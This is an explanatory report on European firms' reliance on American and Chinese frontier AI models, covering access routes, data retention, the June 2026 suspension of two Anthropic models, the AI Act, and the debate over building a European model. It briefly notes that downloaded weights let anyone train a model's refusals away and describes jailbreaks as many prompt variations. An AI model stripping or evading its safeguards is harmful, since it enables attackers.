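# European Firms' Dependence on Foreign Frontier AI Models and the EU's Leverage over AI Safety

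## What European firms buy, and who controls it

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, code and images to answer questions, write software and do office work. The most capable models come from a few companies, known as frontier labs, almost all of which are American or Chinese. A bank in Paris or a machine builder in Stuttgart that wants the best model therefore buys it from a foreign company, whose government can restrict the sale. This risk was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the United States government ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco lab behind the Claude models, to keep two of them from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer.

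### The makers and their home states

As of December 2026, the leading closed models come from four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). Customers can use these models only through a service run by the maker or by a licensed cloud company. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and run the model on their own machines. The best-known Chinese ones are Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of DeepSeek and Zhipu. A few American companies also release weights, including Nvidia with Nemotron and Amazon with Ergo. Mistral of Paris, Europe's main maker of general-purpose models, released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois*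 (2026) placed it close to the Chinese open-weight models and well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

The capability gap is the difference in measured performance between the best available model and a given alternative. Researchers state it in points on a test, in months, or in the tasks that only one of the two models can finish. For instance, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 31 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index, a lag of about three months.

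The United States and China also account for about ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The study calls these two countries "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

### Three routes to a model

Firms mostly pay for inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. They can get it from the model's maker, from a cloud company, or by running downloaded weights on machines they control. Large firms mix these sources. *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* (Marchandon, Reuters) reports that Siemens uses DeepSeek, Qwen and Nemotron alongside other American and European models, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, though it does not yet make meaningful use of DeepSeek. One reason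 to mix is to limit the switching cost, meaning the money, time and quality lost in moving from one model to another. The French software company ChapsVision told Reuters that, for its purposes, sovereignty means having a credible alternative ready if someone cuts off a key service.

The route decides who can read the firm's data, who can change the model and who can switch it off.

**The maker's own service.** The firm's software sends each request, or prompt, over the internet to machines that the maker runs. The maker has to process the text to answer it, so the firm's protection depends on what the maker promises to do with the text afterwards. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, the company by default keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for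 it to keep nothing. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safeguards) that consists of hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

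These terms can change quickly. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by early September Anthropic was backing away from the rule because business customers had objected, and that it now allows some of them to use the models with no retention. Customer pressure can therefore change the terms, but only after the maker has set them. The maker can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Anthropic restored one of the two suspended models to foreign users in July, it tightened the guardrails, the filters that block certain requests. Finally, the maker can withdraw the model, by its own choice or because its government orders it to.

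**A cloud company's service.** Many firms already rent computing from a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All three also sell access to Claude, and a firm may prefer to add a model to a contract it already has. The firm then gets the model through the cloud company instead of its maker, which changes who sees the data. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers Claude through Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. AWS's *Data retention* states that, for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, AWS keeps prompts and answers in its own systems for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. InfoQ (2026) reported that at launch customers turned on a setting that let AWS share their data with the model's maker. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and no longer acts on it.

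The product name matters because Anthropic also sells a "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic itself holds the retained data under the same controls as on its own service. Many European firms ask for data residency, a contractual promise that the supplier will store, or both store and process, their data in a named region. AWS's retention settings apply region by region, and if a customer lets requests overflow into other regions, the retained text stays in whichever region processed it.

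A cloud contract does not protect a firm if the model's maker shuts off access. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to the two models for all users, and AWS did. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers of the big clouds lost the models at the same moment as everyone else because the legal duty lay on the model's supplier, whichever company served it. When the order ended, Anthropic reopened its own services on July 1 but gave no date for the clouds, promising only to restore access "as quickly as possible". So a firm that buys through a cloud company keeps its data from the maker, at least on Bedrock, but two companies can cut off its access.

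**Downloaded weights.** The firm downloads a copy of the model itself. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code needed to study or rebuild the model. Most releases include only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

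If a firm runs a model's weights on its own servers, nobody outside the firm sees its prompts. The French telecoms company Orange compared this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The comparison is fair for data privacy, but unlike a painting, a model writes code and gives advice, and the buyer cannot inspect its training data. The firm can adapt the model to its own documents or remove its safety training, and no one else can alter its copy.

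No government can switch off a copy that already sits on a European server. Woodward and Rogoyski regard this as the main strategic value of open weights for dependent states. Mistral offers a small precedent. It retired its hosted version of an early model, Mistral 7B, in March 2025, but the licence on the downloadable weights stayed valid, according to *Mistral AI* on the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Access to future models is less secure. Moonshot or Alibaba could stop releasing weights, or Beijing could stop them, and in July 2026 reports circulated that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and declined it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights, and machines able to run them, rather than count on a download site staying open.

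Hardware is a real obstacle. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) counts about 1.05 trillion parameters in Mistral Large 4. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about a terabyte of fast memory. Many firms will rent machines of this size, and the hosting company can then, at a minimum, cut off their access.

### The layers underneath

An AI service has several layers: the chips, the data centre that houses them, the cloud software that rents them out, the model, and the application that employees use. Each layer can come under a different jurisdiction, meaning a state's legal power over a company, its data and its services, wherever the machines are. For example, a French bank might build an assistant for its credit analysts on an American model that it buys through an American cloud company and runs in that company's Frankfurt data centre.

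| Layer | In the bank's case | States with the most direct hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Software that the bank wrote for its analysts | France and the EU |
| Model | A closed model from an American lab | United States |
| Cloud | An American hyperscaler's service | United States, through the parent company; the EU, for sales in Europe |
| Data centre | Building, power supply and staff in Frankfurt | Germany and the EU |
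| Chips | An American design, made in Taiwan or South Korea | United States, through export rules; Taiwan or South Korea, as the place of manufacture |

Germany has full authority over the building, but that authority would not have kept the model running on June 12. A data residency clause does not determine who can access the bank's records either. The bank has bought something like data localisation, where the data sits inside a country but foreign companies may still manage it. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes this from data sovereignty, where the country also controls the technology that stores and processes the data.

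Chips are the layer of the AI supply chain that Europe can least avoid importing. Mistral trained its large model in its own European data centres, but on 3,800 Nvidia processors. The EU's planned "gigafactories", sites of about 100,000 AI processors each, will also run on imported chips. Still, dependence on chips is milder than dependence on a service. If the United States banned exports of Nvidia's processors to France, a French AI supplier would lose its next delivery but keep the processors it already had. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar contrast between the Cold War controls, which covered machines and blueprints, and the June 2026 order, which covered a running service and took effect at once. European companies also supply equipment and components used to make chips. The Innovator, citing a report by the think tank The Future Society, lists Austria's EV Group, with 56% of the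 wafer-bonding segment, and Germany's Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics in the chip-printing machines of the Dutch company ASML.

How much control is enough depends on who needs it. Singh and Sengupta give a country a sovereignty score, S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where D, C, M and N measure its control, from 0 to 1, over data, computing, models and the values built into them, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.8 on three of these and only 0.2 on models still reaches 0.65. The score is a reasonable way for a finance ministry to divide a budget, but it suits the bank poorly, because strength in one layer cannot make up for the loss of another. If the bank loses the model, its analysts lose their assistant, even though the application is French and the data centre is in Germany.

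### The EU's rules for model makers

The EU has its own legal power over foreign labs through the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has duties under the Act, wherever it has its headquarters. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the thresholds in training computation. A model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations counts as general-purpose, and its maker must meet transparency obligations and respect EU copyright law. Above 10²⁵, the EU presumes that the model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its maker must also test it for dangerous capabilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure against theft and attack. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers.

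A maker can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four specified risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Each company chooses how much risk it accepts, but must set that level before deciding whether to release a model. When the Code was published, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support, and Meta refused to sign.

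These duties fall on the lab, not on the French bank. They matter beyond Europe because of the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies apply them everywhere or other states copy them. CSET considers it plausible that labs will apply these rules everywhere, because training a model of this size costs so much that a lab is unlikely to build a separate one for Europe.

All this assumes that the labs want to stay in the European market on the EU's terms. The EU has leverage over a lab if the lab would lose more by refusing to change its conduct than by changing it. A lab that left would lose its European revenue. But if its European customers cannot work without its model, its departure would hurt them too, and the Commission may hesitate to enforce a rule that could drive it out. This raises two related questions. How much capability will European firms give up to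 escape another state's jurisdiction? And does their dependence on the labs weaken the EU's leverage over how those labs handle safety?

Europeans already disagree about how much to give up for access to frontier models. *Europe 2031*, a scenario of the continent's decline, depicts a Europe "economically and politically sidelined" after losing that access. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Caffarra (2026) objects less to the premise that Europe needs these models than to what she takes such arguments to imply, that Europe should give almost anything to keep them, including energy and permitting incentives for the hyperscalers.

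## The case for buying the most capable model

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, now holds much of the position that Caffarra attacks. In her State of the Union speech on September 16, 2026, she told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence".

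Europe has strong machine builders, drug makers, hospitals and banks, but only one large maker of general-purpose models. Supporters of buying the most capable model therefore see models as an input, like electricity, and argue that firms should buy the best one on sale and put their own money into using it well. They say a public effort to reach the frontier would cost billions and probably fail, and that firms forced to use a weaker European model in the meantime would lose business to rivals abroad.

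### Who argues for it

Some supporters sell applications, which are software built on a model for a particular job. One is Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Junestrand thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and sees Europe's chance in applications that run on bought models. Cornelißen adds that both sides have commercial interests, since Mistral is raising capital to build models and its opponents' businesses depend on models they buy.

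The Commission is turning the idea into a programme. Its summary of the *State of the Union 2026* speech (2026) lists promised initiatives in health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, where Europe has the data and industrial AI has large potential. On November 13, on the way into an EU summit in Dublin, von der Leyen again urged Europe to use its manufacturers' data, as B.T. reported in *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026). On November 30 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan with ten measures for the years to 2030, which Gaveas (2026) summarised in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*. Snabe says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*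 (2026), so firms buying AI are under as much time pressure as those building it.

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, made a more cautious case in February 2026. *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* argues that the rules a model maker obeys matter more than where it comes from, since a European company can also break European standards. Bruegel opposes "buy European" rules and supports only enough public investment in computing to keep the economy going if foreign supply fails.

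*Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a post Grimm co-wrote for the newsletter Silicon Continent, made the case most bluntly in June, days after Anthropic switched off its two models. It argues that depending on American models is no different in kind from depending on American software. Google made a great deal of money in Europe over twenty years, and Europeans got Maps, Gmail and Search.

### How the economic argument works

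The case for buying the most capable model starts from the view that companies applying AI will keep more of the profit than companies building models. A company that builds an application knows its customers' trade, has their data and can switch models when a better or cheaper one appears. Bruegel thinks that Europe can tune models on small, specific datasets and fit them into industrial production, and notes that the United States leads in development but has yet to turn AI adoption into productivity gains. One reader of Silicon Continent compared the industry to a barbell, with lasting profit going to chip makers at one end and companies that install AI in workplaces at the other, while the model makers in the middle depend on suppliers they cannot replace and can easily lose customers.

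On this account, competition eliminates the model makers' profits. Bruegel expects any lead at the frontier to be short, because computing keeps getting more efficient and rivals can copy the leader. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly built its success in early 2025 on distillation, or training one model on another's output. If no lab can stay ahead for long, none can charge much above its costs, and the buyers keep the gain.

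The cost of staying at the frontier keeps growing. Grimm and a co-author expect Meta to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget of $114 billion. Meta also offers top researchers over $100 million each, and it is still failing to catch up. France and Germany tried something similar with less money in 2005, when they set out to build a rival to Google called Quaero. They fell out, Germany started its own project, Theseus, and both projects had ended by 2013. A latecomer would also have to spend billions before it earned anything. Mistral's reported revenue was less than one per cent of Anthropic's.

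Grimm and a co-author argue that in lawsuits, financial trading, job applications and competition between firms, a tiny advantage can bring an enormous payoff. A law firm whose model misses the decisive precedent, for example, can lose the whole case. Some tasks are also beyond an older model, however many times someone asks. After using Fable, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew, Grimm and the co-author found its predecessor Opus 4.8 "painful to use" even for work it had once done well. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts consulted by the AI Office also considered models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute, though they wanted the EU to strengthen its own capacity.

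Grimm and the co-author also argue from history that Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost much of the twentieth century trying to replace imports with domestic goods, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining world manufacturing. The contrast is real, but the Asian cases support buying first and building later at least as well as they support buying alone. Taiwan imported technology and also put public money into founding TSMC, now the most important chip manufacturer in the world.

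Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface, whom Soares and Jahangir interviewed, makes a related objection. She agrees that Europe need not win the race to build ever larger models, but says that skill at the frontier builds on itself, and that without enough technical depth in models and hardware, Europe may not keep its advantage in applications either.

### Does competition hold prices down?

The price of the most capable model depends on how far ahead it is and how much that lead is worth to the buyer. Suppose the best model saves a law firm €100 on each contract it reviews, while the next best saves €70 and costs €10. The firm keeps €60 with the cheaper model, so the maker of the best one can charge up to €40 before the firm switches. If a second lab matches the best model, the two will undercut each other until the price nears the cost of running it.

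If Bruegel is right that models converge quickly, prices will stay low, but a European or Chinese model will soon be nearly as good as the American ones, so firms will have less reason to insist on them. If Grimm and the co-author are right that small differences between models are worth a lot of money, firms should insist on the best model, and a lab with a clear lead can charge them for it. Buyers get both the best model and a low price only while two or more labs are tied for the lead.

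That may be roughly where things stand, but it means relying on competition among only a few labs. In June, Grimm and the co-author judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled further ahead of Google's lab over the past year. A reader of Silicon Continent observed that more than two sellers find it very hard to keep prices up by unspoken agreement, but this is less reassuring if the top of the market shrinks to two. Another reader, who wants Europe to own some models, called the assumption that competition will stop model makers from extracting rents "A BIG IF". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar argument from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that the owner of a closed model sets its price, its permitted uses and the versions on offer.

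Older models do limit what a lab can charge for ordinary work, because most buyers have fixed budgets and may settle for last year's version, as they do with phones and cars. An older model is good enough for a firm that sorts invoices, but probably not for a trading desk. Grimm and the co-author also admit that the leading labs' advantage may not last. Google sells millions of its chips to Anthropic instead of giving them to its own lab, which they take as a sign that Google expects less from near-term progress than Anthropic does. If progress slowed, other companies, including European ones, could catch up.

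Even fierce competition does nothing about jurisdiction. Anthropic and OpenAI can undercut each other on price, but both answer to Washington.

### Does heavy use protect the buyer?

Grimm and the co-author reply that Europe should become so large a customer that cutting it off would hurt American companies. They cite Nvidia, which lobbies the Trump administration for permission to sell chips to China because that market matters so much to it. But Nvidia has to lobby because Washington restricted those sales despite the market's importance, so the example also counts against their argument.

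How much a lab loses when a customer leaves also depends on whether it has spare computing capacity. A lab with idle processors loses the customer's whole payment, while a lab that already sells everything it can run loses very little, because it can sell the freed capacity to the next customer in the queue. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Juijn, a co-author of the scenario, expects computing power to become very scarce within a couple of years and concludes that American labs would then have little reason to keep serving Europe. If Juijn is right, heavy use of American models will not protect Europe.

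### Trading energy and sites for access

*Europe 2031* starts from this fear. AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it in a personal capacity. *Europe 2031* says some of them had worked on European AI legislation or on the national AI strategies of Germany and the Netherlands. The June 11, 2026 version dates from the day before the suspension. In the scenario, access to frontier models becomes "a favour, not a right". An American executive order sends new models through a classified review, and Washington picks the trusted partners who get them first. Europe has little to bargain with because, according to *Europe 2031*, it has five per cent of the world's AI computing power, against eighty for the United States.

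One proposed remedy is for Europe to gain bargaining power by offering American labs and hyperscalers the electricity, land and building permits they need for data centres. Europe would provide these quickly, in special economic zones, and in return the companies would guarantee access to frontier models and keep the sites under European jurisdiction. Countries such as the Netherlands, Germany and France could also form a coalition with other middle powers, including the United Kingdom, and bargain together.

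The plan keeps the benefits of buying and tries to insure against losing access, but the guarantee is its weak point. A lab can promise to serve its European customers, but its government can stop it from doing so, as the June suspension showed. Washington would therefore have to join the agreement, and trade agreements usually let a state restrict exports for national security, which is the reason a government would give for cutting off a frontier model.

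The guarantee would therefore hold only as long as the Americans stood to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Data centres in Europe might ensure that, because the EU could tax them, fine their owners or threaten their power supply. But Grimm and a co-author write that American companies avoid building their largest data centres in Europe partly because they fear new copyright rules, fines and heavy taxes once they have committed the money. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which whoever has sunk money into a deal is exposed if the other side changes the terms. The more leverage the sites gave Europe, the more it would have to pay to get them built.

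That payment may be large. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner points out that Europe starts behind on electricity costs, grid access and permits. To win the data centres, it would have to offer tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power, and most of the new capacity would run American models on American infrastructure. Grimm and a co-author, who want access to American models as the scenario's writers do, interviewed several European data centre companies, and all of them said nobody would build at scale in Europe without subsidies.

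The power would also come from the grid that factories use. In her September *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) said that Europe had installed more than 80 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the previous year and that about six times as much was still waiting for a grid connection. She also warned that Europe cannot remain an industrial powerhouse with structurally high energy prices. If Europe will profit from AI through industry, a deal that makes industrial power more expensive or scarcer undermines its own purpose.

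### What the critics say

Caffarra objects to more than the price. She asks who would hold the power after ten years of a bargain in which America builds the models and Europe supplies the factories. Rents go to the side with more bargaining power, which is the side with better alternatives. Once a factory has built one lab's model into all its systems and runs on that lab's infrastructure, it has no alternative, and she does not expect a contract signed at the outset to protect it for long. She cites app stores as a precedent. Europeans expected fair terms because app stores need apps, but with only two stores and two million apps, the stores had more bargaining power.

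She also distrusts promises about data. To be useful in a factory, a model would need access to its processes, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and margins, and she sees no reason to believe that all this would stay in Europe. This is a suspicion, and she cites no case of a lab breaking such a promise. Her argument about bargaining power is stronger, though her own article weakens it a little. She notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap and that European firms are adopting them widely, so those firms have the alternative that she says a factory would lack. Whether they can use it depends on the switching cost. Cornelißen recommends keeping that cost low from the start by writing prompts and tests that do not depend on one supplier and naming a replacement model that the firm could run itself. A factory that did this could buy the best model without falling into the trap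 Caffarra describes, at least for the software it controls.

*Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also criticises the scenario's method. It objects that a captivating story hides value judgements and guesses that should be defended openly. Europe 2031 (2026) describes itself as "disciplined imagination, not a prediction", but its recommendations make sense only if the story is fairly likely. AI would have to become so powerful that an economy without the best model collapses, and a model a few months behind would have to be no substitute. Raschka puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the leader, and that gap would have to matter far more than it seems to today.

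It is also unclear who would do the bargaining. The scenario's writers favour a coalition, but Grimm and a co-author think that acting through the whole EU could weaken Europe in a stand-off over access, because eastern members need American troops to deter Russia and might give way. The two would leave more to national governments, which control permits, energy and taxes. The Netherlands, for example, could loosen the planning laws that slow ASML's expansion, and Germany could restart its nuclear plants to make electricity cheaper.

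## The case for a European frontier model

On October 15, 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, published a LinkedIn essay, "Build or surrender", in response to people who would rather buy frontier models than build them. He called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China. Readers can check much of the essay against what Europe has built so far, what it cost and who paid.

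### What Mensch argues

Mensch's essay starts with the internet. He writes that Europe built applications and left the platforms to others, and that European companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. That is more than the EU's annual budget, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Mensch expects AI to add to this spending. Constantin reports that Mensch warned on an October 20 talk show that applications built on American or Chinese models would give Europe a "big trade balance problem".

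The €260 billion is what Europeans spend, not what they lose, because they get working software for the money and a European supplier would have charged for it too. Mensch's argument about profit is more interesting. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* reports that he told a National Assembly hearing in May 2026 that Europe cannot rebuild a cloud industry by selling basic computing at thin margins. He said it has to start with high-margin AI services and work down to the cheaper layers. That plan depends on models staying profitable, so it fails if Bruegel is right that competition will erode the model makers' profits.

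Mensch's next argument is about control. Nobody owns the open protocols that the internet runs on, such as HTTP, but the owner of a closed model can change its price or withdraw it, harming every firm that has built on it. He cites the June suspension, which was decided outside Europe.

Closed labs already forbid some uses. In one cybersecurity test by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, a model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. Maier reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 82 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and some other closed models score almost nothing because they refuse the task. A security team that needs this work has a reason to want another supplier. But the labs built those refusals to keep attackers from using the models. Mistral says its own model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests, and Maier points out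 that anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. So part of the control Mensch offers is freedom from American labs' safety rules.

Mensch argues against simply downloading Chinese weights, because a user who contributes nothing has no say over what comes next, when, or under which licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he writes. Cornelißen agrees but applies the same argument to Mistral, since for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is just as much someone else's as one from San Francisco. The Paris model does come under a different legal framework, which matters when an authority demands access, but the firm still depends on its supplier unless it has prepared to switch to another.

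The essay also argues on security grounds that a state must be able to inspect and adapt the systems it uses and be sure it will not lose access to them. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, made a similar point in Vienna in September. According to Huxiu, she expects AI to check goods at the border, choose which tax returns to audit and settle bank payments within a few years. A foreign government that could cut off such systems would have enormous leverage in a tariff dispute.

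Huxiu suggests that the two camps are talking about different markets. Max Junestrand of Legora, who builds on bought models, is right about everyday work such as emails and contract summaries, which many suppliers can do. Mensch is right about cyber defence, scientific research and critical infrastructure, where governments may ration access. Junestrand conceded part of this when he told Politico that getting the newest models later than American firms was of course a competitive disadvantage.

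Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, made the argument about talent in a reply under the essay. He wrote that young researchers learn how the technology really works at frontier labs, and that the labs' alumni found new companies. Huxiu adds that papers often leave out the most valuable skills, such as scheduling tens of thousands of processors or rescuing a training run that has gone wrong. Mistral's history is mixed evidence, because the founders of this European alternative trained at American labs, one at Google DeepMind and two at Meta's research lab in Paris. Huxiu responds that a head office can close a branch office whenever it wants.

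### Support from DeepL and the French Council

Jarek Kutylowski, who runs DeepL, a German company known for its translation software, told Politico that Europe needs "the whole value chain of AI" and gave software engineering as his example. Companies now spend on AI models part of what they used to spend on engineers' salaries. A salary in Munich is taxed and mostly spent in Germany, whereas the money for a subscription to an American model goes to the United States. But a firm that switches presumably does so because the model is cheaper, and it keeps the savings. Whether Germany as a whole loses depends on how large those savings are and what happens to the engineers.

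The June suspension moved some official advisers in the same direction. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council that month, treats the suspension as the first use on AI models of a "kill switch", the power to turn off a digital service remotely. The Council considers a long or large-scale shutdown of office software or cloud hosting unlikely, but it points out that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under American sanctions since 2025, has already lost access to American digital services.

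The Council reads the order as part of Washington's effort to contain China, which had until then relied mainly on export controls on Nvidia's best chips. Closing the models to foreigners also makes it harder for Chinese labs to distil them. If that reading is right, Europe lost access because of a dispute between the United States and China, and good relations with Washington would not have prevented it.

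The Council wants governments to favour European suppliers in their purchasing, and large industrial firms to create more demand for them. It also wants to reserve part of the capacity of public supercomputers, such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany, for frontier research. Finally, it sees a chance to recruit developers from American labs, since many of them are foreigners whom the restrictions affect directly.

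The Council is sceptical about offering European sites and electricity in return for access. It writes that data centres on French soil may help in negotiations, but they would not stop Washington from switching off an American service, and they do little for Europe if American companies use most of the capacity. In a footnote, the Council concedes that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet, which weakens the case for urgency and makes a European model that trails the best ones look more acceptable.

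### What Europe has built

Mensch founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The company released the Mistral 3 family, with models of 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, in December 2025 and Large 4 in October 2026. Several smaller European models have come out over the same period.

| Model | Maker and release | Parameters | Licence | Hardware | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
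| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, October 2026 | 1.05 trillion, 49 billion active | Mistral's own; free except for companies that sell access to models | Eight Nvidia B300 processors, or four GB300 for the compressed version | Coding, cyber defence, finance, manufacturing |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, December 2025 | 675 billion, 41 billion active | Apache 2.0 | One server with eight Nvidia A100 or H100 processors | Document analysis, coding, workflows that use other software |
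| Kolibri | Aleph Alpha (Germany), October 2026 | 78 billion, 3.5 billion active | Apache 2.0 | About 78 GB of memory | Reasoning in German and English |
| Apertus | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, September 2025 | 8 or 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | About 8 or 70 GB of memory | Research and public services, in a very wide range of languages |
| EuroLLM | European universities and companies, from 2024 | Up to 22 billion | Apache 2.0 | Up to about 22 GB of memory | Text and translation in the EU's official languages |

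The memory figures for the last three models are based on one byte per parameter and exclude the memory needed for the text the model is processing. Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the notices.

Several of these models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of Large 4 contains 128 blocks called experts, and the model passes every token (a word or piece of a word) through four of them and one that all tokens share. It therefore uses only about five per cent of its parameters at a time, which makes it fast. But the next token may use any expert, so all of them have to stay in memory. The text in progress also takes up memory, which Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* puts at about 81 kilobytes per token for Large 4. A request that fills its million-token window therefore needs more than 80 gigabytes on top of the weights.

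This is why the smaller models matter to firms without a data centre. Kolibri fits on one recent data-centre processor. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists even the A100, a chip from 2020, as suitable for that mid-sized model. A firm that only wants to search its own German documents could run Kolibri, but not Large 4, in a server cupboard.

Large 4's licence is stricter than those of the other models in the table. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that a bank may run the model internally for free, and a software company may build it into a product as long as customers cannot use the model freely. But any company, European or American, that sells access to models through a hosted service, or whose affiliate does, needs a separate licence from Mistral for every commercial use. Moonshot asks for such an agreement for Kimi K3 only when a group's revenue exceeds $20 million,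 so a small European host can offer the Chinese model on easier terms than the French one. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted on October 9, three days after the launch, that Mistral's documentation still showed "Coming soon" under both weights and licence. Mistral published both on October 29. Until then, its customers had to wait for a maker to decide what it would release and how, which is the position Mensch warns about.

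Mensch also wants states to be able to inspect their models, but Mistral discloses less than the public projects do. The European Open Source AI Index found neither information about the training data nor any training code for Large 3, so a ministry can test the model's behaviour but not check what went into it. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code for its national model. So the European models that a state could inspect most thoroughly are small ones from universities. Switzerland is not an EU member, though this matters little once the weights are public.

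According to Huxiu, in June the Commission picked EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a larger public model. It will be open, have more than 400 billion parameters and cover all 24 official EU languages. This fits with von der Leyen's September speech only if the Commission wants EUROPA for public services and languages that the market neglects. In that case, EUROPA is not trying to catch up with the leading developers.

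### The cost of staying in the race

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, and Constantin gives its valuation as €21 billion, up from the €12 billion Mensch gave in May. Mensch told the lawmakers that Mistral had 1,000 employees and aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a post by the coding-tools company Kilo, puts Mistral's annualised revenue at just over $400 million in early 2026.

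Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. Even if Mistral reaches its target, it will earn less than two per cent of that. Mistral's September funding round would cover only about ten days of Meta's expected chip spending this year.

The difference in computing is just as large. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors, while Google sells its chips to Anthropic by the million. Mistral plans to increase its capacity sixfold within a year. If the cluster behind Large 4 grew that much, it would have about 23,000 processors, less than a quarter as many as one of the EU's planned gigafactories. Kilo lists €722 million of debt for data centres, a site near Paris that was due to open around June, and a €1.2 billion site in Sweden planned for 2027. Mistral's largest project is a campus near Paris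 with the French state bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX. Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* puts the investment at about €8.5 billion and predicts that the campus will be only medium-sized by world standards when it reaches its full 1.4 gigawatts in 2030.

Mistral's defence is that it achieves a lot with few resources. Franzen (2026) writes in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the training took roughly two months. On 3,800 processors, that is about 5.5 million processor-hours, which would cost less than $30 million even at $5 an hour. But the final run is a small part of the total cost, which also includes failed experiments, data, the reinforcement learning that follows and a science team, which at Mistral numbers about 300. Huxiu estimates that one generation of frontier models costs hundreds of millions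 of euros and that the next costs billions.

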